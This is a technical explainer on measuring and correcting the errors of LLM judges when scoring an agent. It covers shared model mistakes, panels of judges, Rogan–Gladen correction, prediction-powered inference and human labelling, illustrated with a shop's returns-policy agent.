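Models are also more likely to share some kinds of mistakes than others. *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (2026) examined programs in which models had referred to nonexistent parts of software packages. When the invented item was a module (a named section of a package), more than one model had invented it in 55% of cases, compared with 25% for other items. The researchers suggest that gaps in the training data lead models to make up the same modules, while other inventions depend more on the particular request.

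*HalluScore* (2026) defines overlap more loosely, counting any question on which both models invent facts, even if they invent different ones. The overlap was 62% between Claude Opus and Claude Sonnet, and 66% between two DeepSeek models. GPT-5's overlap with most other models was often below 35%, partly because it made fewer errors.

None of these studies measures *s* for a shop's help pages. The headphones error comes from a search result, not from training, so any company's model will probably write "30 days" if it opens only the general page. For questions with a misleading page, *s* could be far higher than the 18% in the example.

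### When the judge relies on its own knowledge

Kim and colleagues also tested how scores change when a strong model supplies the answer key from memory. They used the most accurate model from each company on Helm as the judge, treated its answers as the key, and compared the other models' scores with their true accuracy. Models weaker than the judge scored too high, because every mistake they shared with it counted as correct. In several cases, the largest increases went to models from the judge's own company. Models stronger than the judge scored too low, because their correct answers counted as wrong where the judge was mistaken. A team that tests a cheap agent against keys from the same company's best model should therefore expect the agent's score to be too high.

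A similar bias appears when the judge has no key at all. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, had nine judges mark free-text answers from 39 models as right or wrong, using only what the judges knew. The models also answered the same 8,707 questions in multiple-choice form, which gave the researchers each model's true accuracy and its similarity to each judge. They measured similarity with

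κₚ = (*c*ₒ − *c*ₑ) / (1 − *c*ₑ)

where *c*ₒ is the probability that the two models choose the same option and *c*ₑ is the probability expected from two independent models that are equally accurate. Zero means no more agreement than independent models would show. The formula has the same form as Cohen's kappa, but it takes account of how much probability each model gives to every option.

Judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84. Accuracy explains some of this, since accurate models earn higher scores and also resemble capable judges. After Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy, the correlation was between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, even though the Llama model had scored 51% on the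 multiple-choice version and the small Qwen model 41%.

The study can't prove that similarity causes the higher scores, because nobody can make a model less similar to a judge without also changing the model's abilities. But shared mistakes are a plausible explanation, and they are becoming more common. Goel and colleagues found that, among 130 models, the more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers.

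A correct key should remove most of this problem, because the judge no longer has to supply the answer itself. But some judges in the swapped-key experiment graded from memory anyway. If such a judge shares the agent's mistake, *e* will be highest on the questions the agent gets wrong.

### Panels of judges

Some teams ask several judges and take the majority verdict. This can't help if the reply and the key both wrongly give 30 days, because every judge will correctly report a match. A panel could still reduce the judges' own errors, but only if the judges make different ones.

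Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how far this holds for nine models from seven companies or families. The judges had no key. They read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. The majority view of 100 people served as the right answer. Kohli calculated the number of independent votes that would carry as much information as the panel:

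*n*ₑ = *k* / [1 + (*k* − 1)φ]

Here *k* is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, the formula gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2. Adding more judges can't raise the result above 1/φ, or about 2.6, unless the new judges' errors are less correlated.

All nine judges agreed on 319 items, and 9.1% of those verdicts were wrong. Kohli estimates that independent judges with the same accuracy would have been wrong on about 0.02%. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member 71.8%. On two other sets of questions, the best member clearly beat the panel.

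Choosing judges from different companies hardly helped. A panel of the best judge from each of the seven families was equivalent to only 1.9 independent votes, and the two judges with the most correlated errors, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, came from different companies. The sentences were often ambiguous and people disagreed about many of them, but even on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were equivalent to only 2.7 independent votes.

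Judges with different designs can still make the same errors. A *decision model* returns a probability for each permitted answer and writes no text. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared two decision models, Jev and Perplexity's Decider, with three language-model judges from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. All of them rated essays, chatbot replies and other texts against written criteria. The median verdict of the language models repeated 73 of the Decider's 84 most confident errors and 82 of Jev's 84. Individual language-model verdicts repeated the Decider's errors 86.5% of the time and Jev's 96.0% of the time. If the errors were independent, the rate would have been about half.

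These "errors" are differences from human ratings, and the raters themselves often disagreed. Each decision model made 72 errors on items with several ratings. The raters were unanimous on only 10 of Jev's and 5 of the Decider's. A separate test on health advice gives clearer evidence, because the physicians were unanimous on 11 of Jev's 12 errors and all 12 of the Decider's. The language models repeated Jev's errors in 32 of 36 verdicts, compared with an expected 10. The difference was smaller for the Decider, at 16 compared with about 9.

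One possible cause is that the Decider's published training code labels some of the examples with an OpenAI model closely related to one of the three judges.

More elaborate voting rules don't solve the problem either. *Consensus is Not Verification* tested five open models on yes-or-no questions, drawing 25 answers per question from each model at each of two temperatures. It compared five rules:

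- take the most common answer
- take the most confident answer
- weight each vote by the model's stated confidence
- weight each vote by how popular the model expects its answer to be
- take the answer that gets more votes than the models predicted

The last rule can work in human crowds when a few people know the truth and also expect the majority to get it wrong. None of the five rules consistently beat a single answer, whether the votes came from one model or from all five models pooled. On one set of factual questions, a model whose single answers were right 74% of the time scored between 67% and 80%, depending on the rule. Each set had only 35 to 100 questions, so the study could have missed small gains.

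*No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) also describes a logical limit. When two judges disagree about whether a reply is correct, a tester who doesn't know the answer can still conclude that at least one of them is wrong, but their agreement doesn't show whether they are right. The same reasoning applies to the answer key. If it conflicts with the judges, the tester knows something is wrong but not which of them is at fault, and if the key and the judges all share a mistake, the tester sees no conflict.

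### Which steps add independence

**Checking against a source document** has the strongest support. In *JuryProbe*, Zhou and Lin (2026) asked three small models to judge a set of false claims, first without and then with a trusted reference text. Without the text, all three accepted 15.9% of the claims with a wrong number and 3.1% of those with a wrong name. With it, there was no false claim that all three accepted. Those claims were easy to catch because they differed from the text by a small edit, so the researchers also tested 190 false scientific claims, using the abstracts of published papers as the reference. All three models accepted 10 of these claims without the abstracts and none with them. A panel of larger models accepted 44 of the same claims by majority vote without the abstracts, and checking those 44 against the abstracts reduced the number to 2.

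The reference text has to contain the answer. When the judges were given up to three sentences chosen by a simple keyword search instead of the trusted reference, they still accepted few false claims, but they accepted only 30–33% of true claims, down from about 60%. A reference can also distract judges from errors it doesn't address. The judges accepted about 1% of self-contradictory claims without references, but 14% when they used a reference for every claim.

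In the headphones example, the general returns page is a real source document, but it also causes the shared mistake. The shop gets an independent check only if someone chooses the page without using the agent's search, or gives the model that writes the key all of the returns rules.

**A computation** comes next. In the solar-cell experiment, computed answers let Claude Opus 5.5 reject nearly all of the convincing wrong answers that it accepted without them. But those computed answers also defined what was correct, so the experiment couldn't show how often a program and an agent make the same mistake. A program that works from the order database won't share a model's misconceptions about dates or totals, but if its author took the 30-day period from the general page, it will correctly add 30 days to the delivery date and still repeat the headphones error.

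**A person** probably shares fewer mistakes with the agent than another model does, but the evidence is indirect. Kohli estimates that a panel of ten people is worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes, about twice as many as the nine models. The estimate treats people as interchangeable, and it is biased in their favour because human votes also defined the right answers. Krumdick and colleagues' results show how much a correct human-written key helps a judge, but not how often a person and an agent make the same mistake. A person might still be the best choice for the shop, because the returns manager knows that opened electronics have their own rule, which neither the agent nor the model that wrote the key found. This helps only if the manager answers before seeing the draft.

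**A model from another family** has been studied most directly and adds the least. On Helm, after allowing for accuracy, two models from different companies shared only about 2 points less of their errors than two from the same company. In a small exploratory comparison, Ding also found that GPT-4.1 and Claude models shared some confident wrong answers. A second model is still worth using when nothing better is available, since it will get some of the agent's questions right. If it disagrees with the agent, at least one of them is wrong, but agreement is much weaker evidence that the answer is right.

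The shop can estimate *s* for its own keys. Employees find 50 wrong answers by checking the agent's replies against the rules. The model then writes keys for those 50 questions in its usual way, without seeing the replies, and an employee counts how many contain the agent's mistake. If 20 do, *s* is about 40%, probably between 28% and 54%. If employees used the generated keys to find the wrong answers, they would miss every mistake that the agent and the key share.

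## Measuring the judge's errors and correcting the score

An agent's reported score is usually the share of its answers that the judge passes. False passes raise that share and false fails lower it, whether the mistake comes from the judge or the answer key. If people label a sample of the same answers, evaluators can estimate how often each kind of mistake happens and use those rates to estimate the share of answers that are correct.

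### Labelling a sample

Suppose the shop's agent answers 1,200 test questions and the judge grades every answer. A tester picks 200 of the answers at random, and employees label each one right or wrong. They use the written rules instead of the expected answers, because an error in the expected answers would carry over into their labels.

The employees should not see the judge's verdicts while they work, because any who are swayed by them will make the judge look more accurate than it is. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) found that crowdworkers who saw a model's suggestions on a deliberately ambiguous task were drawn towards them, but it left open whether experts would be less influenced.

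The tester then fills in the two-by-two table:

| | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Employees: right** | 154 | 8 | 162 |
| **Employees: wrong** | 12 | 26 | 38 |

Sensitivity is 154/162, or 95%, and specificity is 26/38, or 68%. The specificity estimate is much less certain because it rests on only 38 answers. Its margin of error is about 15 percentage points, compared with 3 for sensitivity.

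Labelling equal numbers of passes and fails finds more wrong answers, but the counts in the table then have to be weighted. Of 100 passes, about 93 would be right and 7 wrong. Of 100 fails, about 24 would be right and 76 wrong. Unweighted, those counts give a sensitivity of about 80% and a specificity of 92%, both far off. The judge passes about 83% of all answers, so in every 1,000 answers each labelled pass represents 8.3 answers and each labelled fail represents 1.7. Multiplying the counts by those weights gives a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 69%.

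The number of different questions matters as well as the number of answers. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 check short science answers against ten-point checklists. The judge accepted 10.4% of the points that were missing and rejected 0.1% of those present. Five of the 130 checklist points accounted for 25 of its 85 errors. When errors cluster like this, labelling many answers to the same few questions makes the error estimates look more precise than they are, so Zhu calculated the margins of error by resampling whole questions.

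Zhu also shows why a team can't skip the labels. Some statistics from educational testing, such as KR-20, need only the judge's verdicts. KR-20 measures how consistently a test's items rank the people who take it. On the science answers, it was 0.5223 for the judge's verdicts and 0.5231 for perfectly correct ones. In simulations with the judge's error rate held fixed, changing the mix of answers moved KR-20 from 0.01 to 0.68. The coefficient mostly described the test, so a team would have been wrong to report 0.52 as the judge's reliability.

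### Why one agreement figure is not enough

In the shop's sample, the agent's true score is 81%, and the judge agrees with the employees on 180 of 200 answers, or 90%. A judge with the same agreement rate could give the agent 91% by passing 20 wrong answers and failing no right ones, or 71% by failing 20 right answers and passing no wrong ones.

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) prove the general version in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*. If a tester knows only that a judge agrees with the truth at a rate *r*, the judge's score for an agent may be off by up to 1 − *r* in either direction. With 90% agreement, the tester can be sure of ranking two agents correctly only if their true scores differ by more than 20 points. Leading models often differ by a few points at most, and to be sure of ranking them correctly, the tester would need a judge with agreement above 99%.

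High agreement can also come from chance, as with the judge that passes everything, and a correct overall score doesn't rule this out. If an agent is right 95% of the time, a judge that passes a random 95% of its answers agrees with the truth on 90.5% of them (0.95² + 0.05²). Its average score is right, but its verdicts contain no information about which answers are correct.

*Youden's J* exposes such a judge:

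*J* = sensitivity + specificity − 1

*J* is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that passes right and wrong answers equally often, like the random one above. The shop's judge has a *J* of about 0.63. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) recommend in *Balanced Accuracy* that judges be chosen by *J*, or by balanced accuracy, which equals (1 + *J*)/2 and so ranks judges in the same order. They show that plain accuracy depends on how common wrong answers are, and can favour a judge that distorts the pass rate.

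The judge's errors also shrink the differences between agents. If its error rates are the same for two agents, their raw scores differ on average by *J* times the true difference. With the shop's judge, a real improvement of 10 points would raise the raw score by an average of 6.3 points.

### From the pass rate to the true rate

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, correct the raw score with a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening, where an imperfect test has to show how common a disease is. Let θ be the share of answers that are really right, *q*₁ the judge's sensitivity and *q*₀ its specificity. The judge passes a share *q*₁ of the right answers and a share 1 − *q*₀ of the wrong ones, so the expected raw pass rate is

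*p* = θ*q*₁ + (1 − θ)(1 − *q*₀)

Collecting the terms in θ gives *p* = (1 − *q*₀) + θ(*q*₁ + *q*₀ − 1), and solving for θ gives the *Rogan–Gladen correction*:

θ = (*p* + *q*₀ − 1) / (*q*₁ + *q*₀ − 1)

The denominator is *J*. If *J* is zero, the judge gives every agent the same expected score, so no formula can recover an agent's true accuracy from its score.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues work through a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7. Its expected raw score is 0.3 + 0.6θ:

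| True score | Expected raw score | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30% | +30 |
| 50% | 60% | +10 |
| 75% | 75% | 0 |
| 90% | 84% | −6 |
| 100% | 90% | −10 |

This judge overstates the accuracy of agents below 75% and understates it for agents above. The less accurate the agent, the more wrong answers the judge can pass by mistake and the fewer right answers it can fail. The two errors cancel where θ = (1 − *q*₀) / (2 − *q*₀ − *q*₁), which here is 0.3/0.4 = 0.75. If an agent's true accuracy rises 40 points, from 50% to 90%, its expected score from the judge rises only 24 points.

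Suppose the shop's judge passes 829 of the 1,000 unlabelled answers. The corrected score is (0.829 + 0.684 − 1) / (0.951 + 0.684 − 1), or 80.8%.

The shop's judge can also return "not attempted", and the simplest option is to count that as a fail. Lee, Zeng and colleagues also describe a version of the correction for more than two verdicts, which replaces sensitivity and specificity with a table of how often answers with each true label receive each verdict.

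### How precise the corrected score is

A corrected score needs a *confidence interval*, a range calculated by a method that captures the true value in, say, 95% of repeated samples. Leaving out some small adjustments, the interval that Lee, Zeng and colleagues use is

θ ± 1.96 × √[*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + (1 − θ)²*q*₀(1 − *q*₀)/*m*₀ + θ²*q*₁(1 − *q*₁)/*m*₁] / (*q*₁ + *q*₀ − 1)

where *n* is the number of answers that only the judge graded, *m*₀ the number of labelled wrong answers and *m*₁ the number of labelled right ones. Under the square root, the formula adds the uncertainty in the raw score to the uncertainty in the two error rates. Dividing by *J* then magnifies the total, by 1.6 times for the shop's judge and by 5 times for a judge with a *J* of 0.2. The full version adds a few imaginary passes and fails to each count, which makes the interval more reliable in small samples. It also shifts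 the centre slightly and cuts the interval off at 0 and 1.

For the shop, the full formula gives a range of 73.1% to 87.9%, a margin of 7.4 points on either side. Most of the uncertainty comes from the 200 labels, so even having the judge grade an unlimited number of answers would only narrow the margin to about 6.4 points.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues report that about 200 labels give an interval narrower than 0.1 when the judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, the raw score is 30% and the number of judged answers is very large. This case is favourable because that judge gives a raw score of 30% to an agent that is never right, so the lower half of the interval falls below zero and is cut off. Even then, their formula gives a width of about 0.13 with 100 right and 100 wrong labelled answers, and it takes about 180 of each to get below 0.1. For an agent with a raw score of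 84%, the same 200 labels give an interval from about 82% to 100%.

The correction is still worth making if the raw score is the only alternative. In simulations with 200 labels and 1,000 judged answers, the intervals around the corrected score contained the true score about 95% of the time at every level of accuracy. Ordinary intervals around the raw score almost never contained it, except near the point where the judge's errors cancel.

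The split between right and wrong answers also affects the width. When both error rates are low, the interval is narrowest at about

*m*₀/*m*₁ = (1/*p* − 1) × √[(1 − *q*₀)/(1 − *q*₁)]

For the shop, this ratio is about 0.5, or one labelled wrong answer for every two right ones, while a random sample has fewer than one for every four. Nobody knows which answers are wrong before labelling them, so Lee, Zeng and colleagues start with a pilot of about ten of each kind and use it to plan the rest of the labelling.

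### When the error rates change

The shop can reuse the two estimated rates for the next version of its agent, without labelling any more answers, if the judge's chance of passing an answer depends only on whether the answer is right. Lee, Zeng and colleagues show that, under this condition, even a large difference in accuracy between the old and new agents doesn't bias the corrected score.

That condition fails if the judge catches some kinds of wrong answer less often than others. In the earlier example, a single run on 1,000 questions produces 810 right answers, 110 unstable errors and 80 repeated ones. Suppose the judge has a sensitivity of 0.95 and catches 90% of the unstable errors but only 40% of the repeated ones, perhaps because the key contains many of the same mistakes. It then catches 99 + 32 = 131 of the 190 errors, so its specificity is 0.69.

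The developers then fix most of the unstable behaviour. The later agent gets 900 answers right and makes 20 unstable errors and the same 80 repeated ones. The judge hasn't changed, but its specificity has fallen, because most of the remaining errors are the kind it misses.

| | First agent | Later agent |
|---|---|---|
| True score | 81.0% | 90.0% |
| Judge's specificity | 131/190 = 0.69 | 50/100 = 0.50 |
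| Raw score | 82.9% | 90.5% |
| Corrected with a specificity of 0.69 | 81.0% | 93.0% |

The correction gets the first agent's score exactly right but makes the later agent's score less accurate. The later agent's raw score was half a point too high, and its corrected score is 3 points too high. As a result, a real gain of 9 points between the agents appears as 12. Labeling more of the first agent's answers would not help, because 0.69 was the judge's true specificity on those answers.

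Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, derives the size of this error. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity for the new agent differ from the old values by Δ*q*₁ and Δ*q*₀, the corrected score is off by

[θΔ*q*₁ − (1 − θ)Δ*q*₀] / *J*

where θ is the new agent's true score and *J* comes from the old rates. Here Δ*q*₁ is zero and Δ*q*₀ is −0.19, so the error is 0.1 × 0.19 / 0.64, or 3 points. For an accurate agent, a change in sensitivity does far more damage. If the later agent wrote longer replies and the judge's sensitivity fell by 5 points as a result, that change alone would lower the corrected score by 7 points.

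Fiedler found even larger errors with real models. Two judges marked the reasoning of Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on multiple-choice questions, without access to an answer key or the models' final choices. The table shows Gemma's estimated lead over Qwen in percentage points when Mistral Large was the judge, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Method | Mathematics (true lead 0.3) | Biology (true lead 4.8) |
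|---|---|---|
| Raw scores | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) |
| Correction with Qwen's error rates for both | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) |
| Correction with each model's own error rates | −3.7 (−17.6 to 8.1) | −0.2 (−63.5 to 52.8) |

In biology, Gemma was the better model, but the shared correction put it 33 points behind Qwen, and the true difference was well outside the interval. Mistral, the judge, had passed 99% of Qwen's right answers but only 75% of Gemma's. Using separate error rates for each model removed the false certainty but made the interval too wide to use, because the judge's *J* for Gemma was only 0.09. A judge with a good answer key should do much better, though its error rates can still differ between agents.

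Fiedler recommends estimating *J* separately for each model and checking whether the difference is close to zero. This check can rule out sharing the rates but can't prove that sharing is safe. In mathematics, the interval for the difference in *J* included zero, but the shared correction still wrongly showed Qwen ahead.

Repeated errors therefore need their own labelled sample. Lee, Zeng and colleagues suggest correcting each group of answers separately when something besides correctness affects the judge. The shop can form two groups by running the agent several times and separating the questions on which all runs agree from the rest. It labels answers from each group for the first agent, then applies each group's error rates to the later one. Suppose the later agent has 40 unstable questions and again gets half of them right on any one run:

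| Later agent's answers | Number | Judge passes | Specificity in this group | Corrected number right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All runs agree | 960 | 884 | 0.40 | 880 |
| Runs disagree | 40 | 21 | 0.90 | 20 |

The total is 900, which is correct, but this method takes many more labels. Only 80 of the first agent's 780 unanimous answers are wrong, so employees would have to label about 490 of them to find 50 repeated errors. Even then, the score for unanimous answers would have a margin of error of about 8 points either way, because *J* in that group is only 0.35. The method also assumes that the judge will keep catching 40% of repeated errors. If the shop moves its agent to the model that wrote the answer key, the agent and the key may share more mistakes, and the shop will need new labels.

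### Using fresh labels for each agent

The shop can correct the score without sensitivity and specificity if it labels some of every new agent's answers. *Prediction-powered inference*, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, measures how much the judge's average exceeds the true average on the labelled answers and subtracts that difference from the judge's average on the others. In the shop's sample, the judge passed 166 answers and 162 were right, so its average was 2 points too high. Its raw score on the other 1,000 answers was 82.9%, so the corrected score is 80.9%.

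A refinement called PPI++ adjusts how much weight the judge gets:

estimate = *h* + λ(*p* − *p*ₗ)

Here *h* is the share of labelled answers that people marked right, *p*ₗ is the share of the same answers that the judge passed, and *p* is the judge's pass rate on the unlabelled ones. With λ = 1, this is the basic method. With λ = 0, it ignores the judge and reports the human result. The tester chooses the λ that gives the narrowest interval, so a poor judge gets little weight. The table applies each method to the same 200 labels and 1,000 judged answers:

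| Method | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 81.0% | 75.6% to 86.4% |
| Rogan–Gladen | 80.8% | 73.1% to 87.9% |
| Prediction-powered inference | 80.9% | 75.9% to 85.9% |
| PPI++ | 80.9% | 76.6% to 85.3% |

The Rogan–Gladen interval is wider than the one from the human labels alone, so the shop would have done better to ignore the judge for this agent. Lee, Zeng and colleagues derive a condition for when this happens. It implies that a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity can't beat the human labels on its own unless both rates exceed about 85%, even with unlimited judged answers. If both are 95%, the judge helps for agents with a true score between about 6% and 94%. None of the seven judges they tested on human preferences between chatbot answers was good enough, though GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on an easier benchmark.

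Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that, with large random samples from the same set of answers, even basic prediction-powered inference is more precise than Rogan–Gladen unless the judge is perfect. They tried the methods on people's choices between Claude Opus 4 and three other models, with labels for a tenth of the data. Rogan–Gladen intervals were 76 to 96 points wide, which is close to useless, while PPI++ intervals were 27 to 30 points wide. Again, the judge's error rates depended on what it was grading. As the judge, GPT-5.2 had an estimated *J* of 0.46 when Claude's opponent was Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.14 when it was Qwen3-235B, though each estimate came from only about 40 to 50 labels.

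PPI++ was also the only method in Fiedler's biology test that put Gemma ahead, but it estimated the lead at 14.9 points when the true lead was 4.8. The lower end of its interval was 5.9, so the interval narrowly missed the true value. Even the best correction can be inaccurate when the judge is very poor.

These methods need labels that represent the answers they correct. Lee, Zeng and colleagues show that prediction-powered inference becomes biased if the share of correct answers differs between the labelled answers and the answers being scored, while Rogan–Gladen stays accurate as long as the judge's error rates stay the same. In the two-agent example, subtracting the judge's old bias of 1.85 points from the later agent's 90.5% gives 88.7%, which is also wrong. The shop should use PPI++ when it can label a random sample of the current agent's answers. It should use Rogan–Gladen with old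 labels only if it has evidence that the error rates have not changed.

### How many labels a judge can save

Dorner and colleagues prove a limit on what any such method can achieve. If the judge agrees with the truth no more often than the agent is right, no unbiased correction can save more than half of the human labels, however many answers the judge grades. The limit comes from the correlation ρ between the judge's verdicts and the human labels. At best, *n* labels combined with the judge are worth

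*n* / (1 − ρ²)

labels without it. Dorner and colleagues show that ρ² can't exceed one half when the judge is no more accurate than the agent, so the judge can at most double the value of the labels.

The shop's numbers show how the benefit shrinks as an agent improves. For the first agent, ρ² is 0.44, so the judge could save up to 44% of the labels. For the later agent, ρ² is only 0.21. The judge agrees with the truth on about 90% of answers for both agents, but it misses most of the later agent's errors.

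Dorner and colleagues measured how much a model judge could reduce the number of labels needed on a multiple-choice benchmark and on MT-Bench. Adding the judge was as useful as doubling the number of labels only when leading models of the time graded the much weaker Llama 2 7B. They report that earlier projects had rarely gained the equivalent of more than 50% extra labels.

The limit doesn't apply when judging is much easier than answering. The clearest example is a judge with a reliable key, which only has to compare two texts. If a judge makes half as many mistakes as the agent, the limit rises from two times to four times. Reusing old error rates can also save more than half of the labels, but this assumes that those rates still hold, and they didn't for the later agent.

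### Putting limits on the judge's error rates

With few human labels, the estimates of the judge's error rates can be far off, and so can the corrected score. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by restricting each error rate to a range. Within those ranges, it finds the combination of true score, sensitivity and specificity that best explains the human labels and the judge's verdicts together.

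The range is calculated from the labels, and more labels make it narrower. For the shop, catching 26 of 38 wrong answers would give a range for specificity of about 0.59 to 0.76. If all values were equally likely beforehand, this range has a 75% chance of containing the true value.

The method allows some bias in order to reduce random variation. It cut the average squared error by up to about 9% compared with the alternatives. A version that first grouped answers by how confident the judge was, then estimated error rates separately for each group, cut the average squared error by up to about 30% compared with the best alternative. The gains were largest when there were few labels.

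If the shop took the limits from the first agent's labels, they would not fix the correction for the later agent. The judge's specificity on the later agent's answers is 0.50, which is outside the range of 0.59 to 0.76, so the method could not reach the right value. Grouping by the judge's confidence may not separate out the repeated errors either, since a judge can be just as confident when a wrong answer matches a wrong key.

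### When people disagree about the label

All of these corrections treat the human labels as correct. Lee, Zeng and colleagues assume that people agree or have a fixed procedure for settling disputes. People can usually settle a disagreement about a return period by checking the written rule. But if a customer asks about headphones that keep disconnecting, one employee may accept a reply that suggests resetting them, while another marks it wrong because it doesn't mention the warranty.

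Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, give three reasons for such differences. People may interpret the instructions differently, make a slip, or find both labels reasonable but have to pick one. In the last case, two people with the same opinion can give opposite labels. A judge can also seem to disagree with people only because it breaks such ties differently.

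Taking the majority label hides these differences and can lead a team to choose the wrong judge. Guerdan and colleagues had five commercial models rate whether online comments were toxic. The usual method selected a judge that performed 34% worse than the one they chose after allowing for more than one reasonable label. The effect would probably be smaller for questions about a shop's rules, because most of them are less open to interpretation than toxicity.

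They recommend letting people select every label they consider reasonable. If the only options are "right" and "wrong", adding "could be either" serves the same purpose. The shop could have two employees label each answer separately, then discuss the answers they labeled differently. If the difference was a slip, they can correct it immediately. If an unclear instruction caused it, the shop should rewrite the instruction and relabel every answer it affects, including those the employees happened to agree on.

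Some answers will remain open to either label. If the shop leaves them out, as Krumdick and colleagues did, the judge's measured error rates apply only to clear cases. The shop can instead calculate the agent's score twice, counting the open answers first as wrong and then as right. If employees find 158 of 200 answers right, 34 wrong and 8 open, the two scores are 79% and 83%. If a new version of the agent scores 2 points higher, the shop can't tell whether it is better until someone decides what a good reply to those eight questions must include.

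## Using agreement and correctness checks together

The shop can combine the agreement and correctness checks on test questions, but it has only the agreement check on live questions. To find repeated errors there, it has employees read some of the answers that agree.

### Sorting test questions

The tester runs the agent five times on each question, resets everything between runs and groups the answers by meaning. The judge grades one answer from each group against the expected answer, and its verdict applies to every run in that group.

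In the 1,000-question example, the 780 stable questions need one verdict each, and the 220 unstable ones need about 3.5 on average. The judge therefore gives about 1,540 verdicts instead of 5,000.

If the judge passes two different answers to one question, the tester should read both. The key may allow two answers, the program may have split one answer into two groups, or the judge may have passed a wrong answer. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) shows that a judge that looks good overall can still be poor at telling apart answers to the same question. GPT-5 scored four chatbot replies to each of 5,000 prompts. Its scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores overall, but only 0.27 among replies to the same prompt. Choosing the reply it scored highest gave 21% of the improvement over a random choice that a perfect judge would have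 given. GPT-5 rated quality without an expected answer, which is harder than the shop's comparison. The shop can still test how well its own judge tells apart answers to the same question, because its unstable questions supply both right and wrong answers.

The tester then calls a question stable if all five answers agree, and right if the most common answer passes. If the judge made no mistakes and ties counted as wrong, the 1,000 questions would divide like this:

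| | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Stable** | 707: release | 80: correct the agent's knowledge, instructions or tools |
| **Unstable** | 172: find the source of the variance | 41: find the source of the variance, then grade again |

Releasing a question means letting the agent answer it for customers without an employee checking the answer first. About 7 of the 707 are unstable questions that the agent happened to get right five times.

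An agent isn't ready to answer a question for customers if its answers vary between runs, even if the most common answer is right, because each customer gets the answer from a single run. A developer has to find where the runs diverge and remove the cause. If no run gives the right answer, the agent may lack the information it needs, and making its answers agree won't help.

When the agent repeatedly gives the same answer and it is marked wrong, the developer should first check that the expected answer is correct. If it is, the developer can give the agent the page on opened electronics to see whether a bad search caused the error. If the agent still answers "30 days", the error comes from its instructions or from something the model learned in training, and the developer can add the exception for opened electronics to the instructions.

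Any fix can break other answers, so the tester reruns the whole set afterwards. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes a system that automatically rewrote agents' instructions, in which a reviewing model approved a change that cut the share of test cases passed from 88.9% to 33.3%. The tester should also withhold some questions from the developers, who may otherwise fix only the ones they have seen. On Wahi's largest test set, the score rose 11.1 points on the 81 cases used to improve the agent and 10.5 points on the 19 held back, which suggests that the improvement carried over to new cases.

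### How many wrong answers get released

A real judge puts some questions in the wrong cell. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that it passes 95% of right answers but catches only 40% of repeated errors, because its answer key shares many of the agent's mistakes. Of the 787 answers on which five runs agree, it passes about 672 right ones and 48 wrong ones, so 6.7% of the roughly 720 released answers are wrong.

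Now suppose the shop gets its key from an independent source, and the judge catches 95% of repeated errors. About 676 answers remain, and 4 of them (0.6%) are wrong. With either key, the judge rejects about 35 right answers.

The table also shows the results of grading a single run, assuming the judge catches 90% of unstable errors with the first key and 95% with the second.

| Check | Answers accepted | Wrong answers among them | Share wrong |
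|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 190 | 19.0% |
| Five runs agree | 787 | 80 | 10.2% |
| Key with shared mistakes, one run | 829 | 59 | 7.1% |
| Key with shared mistakes, five runs agree | 720 | 48 | 6.7% |
| Independent key, one run | 779 | 10 | 1.2% |
| Independent key, five runs agree | 676 | 4 | 0.6% |

With the poor key, also requiring agreement barely changes the share of wrong answers and rules out 109 more questions. Replacing the key with a better one reduces that share far more, even with a single run. A team that can make only one improvement should therefore get a better key rather than add more runs.

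The key also affects what developers try to fix. With the poor key, the stable-and-wrong cell contains 32 real errors and 35 right answers, so more than half the attempted fixes would damage behaviour that was already right. Wahi's system made such a fix automatically when it deleted the tax rules from the agent's instructions. A software fault had reversed some of the expected answers, so the agent had lost marks for correctly reporting that contracts lacked required tax clauses.

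### Live questions

For live questions, the shop can run the agent several times and send any disagreement to an employee. This catches many errors that vary between runs, but it misses those the agent repeats every time, which can be common. *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models* (2026) reports a test in which twelve models answered 1,700 multiple-choice questions eight times each, with the options in different orders. Depending on the model, 12.1% to 27.0% of the questions received the same wrong answer all eight times.

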